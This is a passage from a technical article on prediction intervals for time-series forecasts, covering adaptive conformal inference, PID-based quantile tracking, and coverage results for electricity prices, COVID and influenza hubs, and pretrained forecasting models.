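| Cost, with one range of errors for all forecasts | 92.1% | 0.520 | 0.665 | $7,083 |
| Cost, with a separate interval for each forecast | 90.6% | 0.551 | 0.750 | $6,911 |

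The quality-driven intervals were 7% narrower than those from quantile regression and covered more outcomes, but their interval score was slightly worse and they reduced the operating cost by less than 1%. He and colleagues achieved the lowest operating cost, 7% below that of quantile regression, by training intervals to minimise it. These intervals were neither the narrowest nor the best scored, and outcomes that fell outside them missed by about 11% of the farm's capacity on average, compared with 4% for quantile regression. An analyst who can specify the cost of a decision may therefore gain more by training on that cost than by minimising width.

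## Forecasting a series that changes over time

A correction learned from past errors gives the right coverage only while new errors resemble the old ones. Suppose the errors in the calibration data were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the 90% interval extends 1.64 on either side of the forecast. If the standard deviation later rises to 1.5, the same interval covers 73% of outcomes. If the standard deviation stays at 1 but the forecasts become one unit too low, the interval covers 74%, and nearly all the missed outcomes lie above it. CQR has the same weakness because its correction is a fixed number.

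Coverage can also fall when nothing about the series has changed. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2022) simulated forecast errors that each equalled 0.99 times the previous error plus a small random change. Intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 72.6% of the next 500, even though they were always calibrated on the most recent errors. Errors that change this slowly can stay outside their recent range for a long time, so the misses came in runs. Most series depend much less on their past. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) proves limits on how far dependence can move coverage above or below the target, and these limits are tighter when the dependence is weaker.

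### Rolling windows

The simplest response to drift is to recalculate the correction regularly from a window of recent errors. A short window adapts quickly to changes in the series, but it contains few errors from the tails. The table shows both effects for independent normal errors whose standard deviation grows by 0.2% a day, which doubles it in just under a year. The target coverage is 90%, and there is one new error each day.

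| Window | Coverage after drift, ignoring sampling noise | Standard deviation of coverage from sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 89% | 5.2 points |
| 60 days | 88% | 3.8 points |
| 250 days | 81% | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 days | 58% | 0.9 points |

Of these four windows, 60 days gives the smallest combined error. A longer window would be better if the drift were slower. It would also be better at a higher nominal level, since a 99% interval needs at least 99 errors to have finite bounds.

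Rolling windows often work well in practice, but *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) points out that they have no theoretical guarantee once the data stop being exchangeable. The analyst also has to choose the window before knowing how fast the series will drift.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level in response to hits and misses. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), keeps a working level α_t, which starts at the target α. For each forecast, the analyst sets the correction to the 1−α_t quantile of past scores. Once the outcome is known, the level changes to

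α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working level and widens the next interval. A hit raises the level slightly and narrows it. The method works with any conformal score, including the one from CQR.

The table shows five forecasts with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. A hit adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the level, and a miss subtracts 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The margins are calculated assuming that past errors have a standard normal distribution.

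| Step | Working level | Margin | Result | Next working level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±1.64 | Hit | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | ±1.62 | Miss | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | ±1.88 | Miss | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | ±2.43 | Hit | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | ±2.33 | Hit | 0.025 |

Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level settles only when about one forecast in ten misses.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the data, the share of misses over T forecasts satisfies

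|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ)/(γT).

The working level always stays between −γ and 1+γ. If it falls below 0, the interval becomes the whole number line, which cannot miss, so the next update raises the level. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers the level. After T forecasts, the level equals α₁ plus γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. Since the level stays within a fixed range, that difference does too, so the gap between the miss rate and α shrinks toward zero as T grows.

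How much the bound says depends on the length of the series and the step size. The table starts the level at 0.1:

| Step size γ | 250 forecasts (about a year of trading days) | 10,000 forecasts (about 14 months of hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | within 72 points | within 1.8 points |
| 0.05 | within 7.6 points | within 0.2 points |

The bound is almost useless for a year of daily forecasts with the smaller step, and it applies only to the long-run average. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that an unexpected shift can make the next interval miss with probability close to one, because the forecaster has to issue the interval before seeing the shift.

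Gibbs and Candès tested ACI with γ = 0.005 on forecasts of the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target coverage of 90%. They measured coverage over moving periods of 500 trading days. With a fixed level, coverage was at times far from 90% for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage stayed within the range that independent misses at a 10% rate would produce. Their main comparison shows four stocks for which the fixed level clearly failed, but ACI did well on all 12.

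Their theory suggests a larger γ when the ideal level changes faster, in proportion to the square root of the size of its changes. When nothing is changing, a larger γ makes the intervals wider on average, because the level still moves around and the width added when it is low exceeds the width saved when it is high. For normal errors and a 90% target, Zaffran and colleagues' approximation gives an increase of about 1.6% when γ is 0.03. But in their simulation with slowly wandering errors, ACI raised coverage from 72.6% to 90% with γ = 0.01 and to 92% with γ = 0.05.

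### When the working level passes 0 or 1

In the five-step example, a third miss in a row would have lowered the working level to −0.030. Each infinite interval counts as a hit and raises the level by only 0.005, so at least the next six intervals would have been infinite. Such intervals help ACI reach its long-run coverage but are useless to the reader. A working level above 1 gives an empty interval or a single point, but this is rarer because a 90% target keeps the level near 0.1.

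An analyst can cap the intervals at a finite width, but then the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Zaffran and colleagues' alternative, AgACI, runs ACI with many step sizes and replaces any infinite bound with a fixed limit. It then averages the bounds, giving more weight to step sizes whose bounds have had low pinball losses. In simulations with 30 step sizes, its coverage was at least 89.8% at every strength of dependence tested. Using the step size with the shortest intervals so far gave too little coverage, for the same reason that searching for the narrowest quantile pair does. A follow-up to ACI, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also adapts the step size over time.

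Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid the problem by adjusting the correction itself, in the units of the score:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(miss_t − α).

Angelopoulos and colleagues call this method quantile tracking. With a target of 90% and η = 10, a correction of 12 units rises to 21 after a miss and falls to 11 after a hit. Ten misses in a row would add 90 units, a large but finite amount. Each update is one step of gradient descent on the pinball loss, so the correction moves towards the 1−α quantile of the scores. If all scores lie between −b and b, the share of misses over T forecasts is within (b+η)/(ηT) of the target miss rate α, and the analyst doesn't need to know b. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the highest recent score.

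On Amazon's share price, coverage for both ACI and the quantile tracker fluctuated noticeably around the 90% target with their default step sizes. Larger steps kept coverage much closer to the target, but ACI achieved this by often returning infinite intervals, while the quantile tracker made far milder changes to its intervals.

The full method adds two parts, modelled on the PID controllers that engineers use to hold a machine at a set temperature or speed:

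q_{t+1} = q̂_{t+1} + r_t(sum of past values of miss − α).

The function r_t grows steeply as excess misses accumulate, which guarantees long-run coverage even if the scores have no limit. The version that Angelopoulos and colleagues use can still reach infinity, but only after a large excess of misses. q̂_{t+1} comes from a second model, the "scorecaster", which predicts the next score's quantile from patterns such as the time of day. The scorecaster helps if the original forecasts leave predictable errors, but otherwise it adds noise and can make both coverage and width less stable.

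More recent methods deal with particular weaknesses:

- *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) recalculates past predictions whenever new data arrive, so old scores reflect the current model. It reduced interval widths by up to about 30% compared with existing online methods.
- *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) keeps a separate ACI level for each predicted state of the series, which suits a series that switches between calm and turbulent periods.
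- *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles forecasts several steps ahead. With weekly forecasts of the value four weeks ahead, the forecaster issues several more intervals before learning whether the first one missed.
- *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers, much as AgACI combines step sizes.

### Tracking each tail separately

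A single working level widens both sides of the interval after any miss. If prices keep landing above the interval, the lower bound falls for no reason. The analyst can instead keep one level for each side, with targets αL and αU:

αL,t+1 = αL,t + γ(αL − miss below) and αU,t+1 = αU,t + γ(αU − miss above).

Suppose both targets are 0.05, γ is 0.05 and an outcome lands above the interval. The upper level falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, which raises the upper bound, while the lower level rises to 0.0525, which raises the lower bound slightly. The long-run bound then applies to each side separately, using that side's target. The two targets can also differ, for example 0.02 and 0.08.

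A second miss above would lower the upper level to −0.045 and make the upper bound infinite. With one level and a target of 0.10, the interval stayed finite after two misses in a row at the same step size. Tracking the two sides separately therefore needs a smaller γ, and it adapts slowly because misses on one side are rarer than misses overall. Angelopoulos and colleagues use separate scores for the two sides, and AgACI weights its step sizes separately for each bound.

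### Electricity prices

Electricity prices are a hard test because they jump when supply is tight and can fall below zero when wind and sunshine are plentiful. A standard method in this field, quantile regression averaging (QRA), uses the point forecasts of several models as the inputs to a quantile regression:

q_τ = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)·p₁ + … + β_K(τ)·p_K,

where p₁ to p_K are the K forecasts of the price. The coefficients minimise the pinball loss at each level, so a model can have a large influence on the upper bound and little on the lower one. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) fits one regression for each of 99 percentiles and sorts any quantiles that cross.

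Quantile regression averaging (QRA) became well known through the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014, where the top two teams in the price track used versions of it. The competition ranked teams by pinball loss, so the result shows that QRA forecast the quantiles well overall, but not that its intervals had the right coverage.

In several tests, the intervals fell short of their nominal coverage. *Advances in probabilistic forecasting* (Weron, 2015) describes a test on Scandinavian electricity prices that used six models, four weeks of data to fit the quantile regression and 26 weeks to evaluate 50% and 90% intervals. If each hour of the day has its own regression, four weeks provide only 28 cases for six inputs. The earlier formula for the shortfall then gives a 90% interval coverage of about 71%, but the real loss should be smaller because six forecasts of the same price overlap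 so much. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) cites a later study of the same market and half-year, in which 90% intervals from quantile regression averaging (QRA) covered 80.9% of prices. Conformal intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.3%, but they were wider.

An analyst with many models can first reduce the number of inputs to the regression. Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron (2016) summarised a large set of forecasts in a few common factors and used those as the inputs. On British prices, the 50% intervals covered 46.7% of observations and the 90% intervals covered 86.8%. The 90% intervals had an average interval score of 25.11, compared with 25.40 for ordinary QRA.

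*Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) compared methods for building 80% prediction intervals for Irish electricity prices, using quantile levels 0.1 and 0.9. Plain quantile regression intervals contained fewer than 80% of prices with every model tried. Quantile regression averaging improved coverage for most models, and conformal methods improved it further. An ensemble of quantile regression and conformal bounds had the best average interval score, 38.37, but the best conformal method alone was close, at 38.43.

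Agrawal and O'Sullivan forecast British prices for every hour of 2025, using only information available at 9:20 on the morning before. They updated the models weekly. Their main neural network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, reads the previous day's prices in order. They corrected its intervals with one fixed set of errors from late 2024 and, separately, with errors from a rolling window of 60 days, which held about 1,440 hourly errors. Both corrections treated the two bounds separately. QRA combined the quantile forecasts of the network, a quantile regression forest and a linear benchmark. The table covers 90% intervals, with widths and scores in pounds per megawatt-hour:

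| Method | Coverage | Width | Interval score | Coverage when the price exceeded £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 82.3% | 36.8 | 67.6 | 8% |
| Quantile regression forest | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 71% |
| LSTM network | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 12% |
| Network, fixed correction | 91.2% | 34.3 | 51.3 | 12% |
| Network, rolling correction | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | 19% |
| QRA of three models | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |

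The rolling correction brought coverage to exactly 90% and balanced the misses, with 4.8% of prices below the interval and 5.2% above. But the interval score got slightly worse, because the correction moved the bounds by the same amount in every hour of a day, whether or not a price spike was likely. Combining the models with QRA helped more. It gave the forest more weight in the tails, where the forest had kept past spikes, and gave the network more weight in the middle.

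The last column covers 52 hours chosen by their outcome, so even perfect intervals would cover less than 90% of them. But the gap between 12% and 65% is large for two methods whose intervals have almost the same average width.

The benefit of fresh data is clearer at the 80% level. The network's intervals covered 77.8% of prices without correction, 84.8% with the fixed correction, and 80.1% with the rolling correction. Errors from late 2024 were evidently larger than those of 2025.

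### Epidemics

Epidemic forecasting has an unusually good public record because forecasters submit quantiles to shared hubs before the outcomes are known. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed weekly death forecasts from 28 models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, covering 55 locations and 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The Hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible forecasts, was more accurate than any contributing model.

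Even so, the ensemble's intervals could have poor coverage for months at a time. In California in the winter of 2020–21, its 80% intervals for deaths four weeks ahead missed the actual count in 8 weeks out of 10 because the forecasts were repeatedly too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied their PID method to the same forecasts, with a scorecaster that used data from all 50 states, and the resulting intervals missed in 3 of the 10 weeks. Other states had similar waves at about the same time, so errors there helped to predict errors in California.

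Individual models' intervals also tended to cover too few outcomes. *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States* reports that its 95% intervals for deaths covered 91% of outcomes one week ahead and 89% two weeks ahead.

*Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* tested forecasts for local hospital trusts in England. At 14 days ahead, the 50% intervals from an average of three models covered 46% of outcomes, but the 90% intervals covered only 76%. If the errors were normal and every interval were too narrow by the same proportion, 46% coverage for the 50% intervals would imply about 87% for the 90% intervals. The forecasts were therefore wrong mainly in the tails, and checking only the 50% intervals would have missed most of the problem.

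The influenza hub, FluSight, has a similar design. For the 2024–25 season, it asked teams for 23 quantiles of weekly hospital admissions in 53 regions, up to three weeks ahead, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. The levels run from 0.01 to 0.99 and include the bounds of 50% and 95% intervals.

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* calculated the coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals across states and territories for each week. The lowest weekly figures were:

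| Season | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 75% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 29% | 15% |

Coverage reached 100% in the best weeks of both seasons but was worst when admissions were changing quickly. The lowest weekly coverage in 2022–23 came in late November. Influenza often rises in many states at once, so misses cluster in the same weeks. Average coverage over a season can therefore look acceptable even when the intervals miss often in the weeks hospitals most need them.

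The coverage of a single model's 50% intervals can also be far from 50%. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that 50% intervals from an early version of one model covered 36% of outcomes in 2022–23, and attributes part of the problem to a mismatch between observed and generated weeks. The model's ranking improved markedly in later seasons.

Weighting models by their recent performance requires choosing a window, as a rolling correction does. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* compared weighted ensembles with a plain median of all forecasts for 2022–23. For national admissions, the best weighted ensembles used windows of four or six weeks and had a weighted interval score 3% lower than the plain median's, but none of them had 95% coverage closer to the target. For states and territories, the best used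 a two-week window and scored 13% lower, and all the weighted ensembles had better 95% coverage than the median. Such a short window may have been enough because states provide many outcomes each week.

### Pretrained models that output quantiles

Some recent models are trained on large collections of time series and can forecast a new series without further training. Many of them output quantiles directly, so the user doesn't have to fit a quantile regression but is limited to the levels the developers chose. Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, for example, output the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so the widest interval they give directly is 80%. For this reason, *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) left the models' own intervals out of its comparison at 95%.

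Other models output a wider range of quantile levels. Chronos-2, which Amazon released in 2025, outputs 21 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, so it can give a 90% or 98% interval directly. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a model with eleven levels. Over all the model's test data, the share of outcomes below each quantile was within 1.4 percentage points of the intended level, though the two intervals its developers checked contained slightly fewer outcomes than intended.

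A user who needs a 90% interval from a model that only predicts quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 can widen the 80% interval with a conformal correction. For a standard normal outcome, the correction moves each bound of ±1.28 outwards by 0.36. The results for CQR showed that starting from a narrower interval is not a disadvantage in itself. The user needs past forecasts and outcomes to calculate the correction. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a pretrained model needs no training data from the new series, which leaves more of the series' history for calibration.

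Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five pretrained models and found them consistently better calibrated than two baseline models, with no general tendency towards intervals that were too narrow or too wide. A larger study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), tested 14 models on 55 data configurations and found bigger problems. For each of the levels from 0.1 to 0.9, it compared the share of outcomes below the quantile with the intended share. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, first with all forecast horizons pooled and then with each horizon checked separately:

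| Model | Output | Horizons pooled | Each horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Density | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantiles | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Probabilities of value ranges | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Sundial-Base | Sampled paths | 14.7 | 16.8 |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model can have no general bias and still be several points off on individual data sets, too high on some and too low on others. Adler and colleagues also pooled the horizons, which lets errors at short and long horizons cancel. The 80% intervals from Sundial, the worst model in the table, covered only 40% of outcomes.

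The 2026 study also tried to correct the quantiles by relabelling them. For example, if 15% of past outcomes fell below a model's 0.1 quantile, the method uses a lower quantile instead. On daily traffic data from Seattle, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Across all models, relabelling based on the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the pooled error on later ones by 37%. When the relabelling was based on forecasts from random dates, the reduction was 67%. Much of the difference is probably due to drift, since random dates include periods close to the test forecasts. A user who judges a correction on a random split will therefore tend to overestimate how well it works on future data.

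Relabelling treats every forecast alike, so it leaves errors that depend on the size of the forecast. When Moirai-Small predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, although its overall calibration looked good. Another 2026 study, *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, found a similar fault in a model built for a single market. That model's 80% intervals covered 81.2% of electricity prices overall, and Chronos-2's covered 78.3%. But the single-market model's intervals covered only 64% of prices below 1,000 rupees per megawatt-hour.
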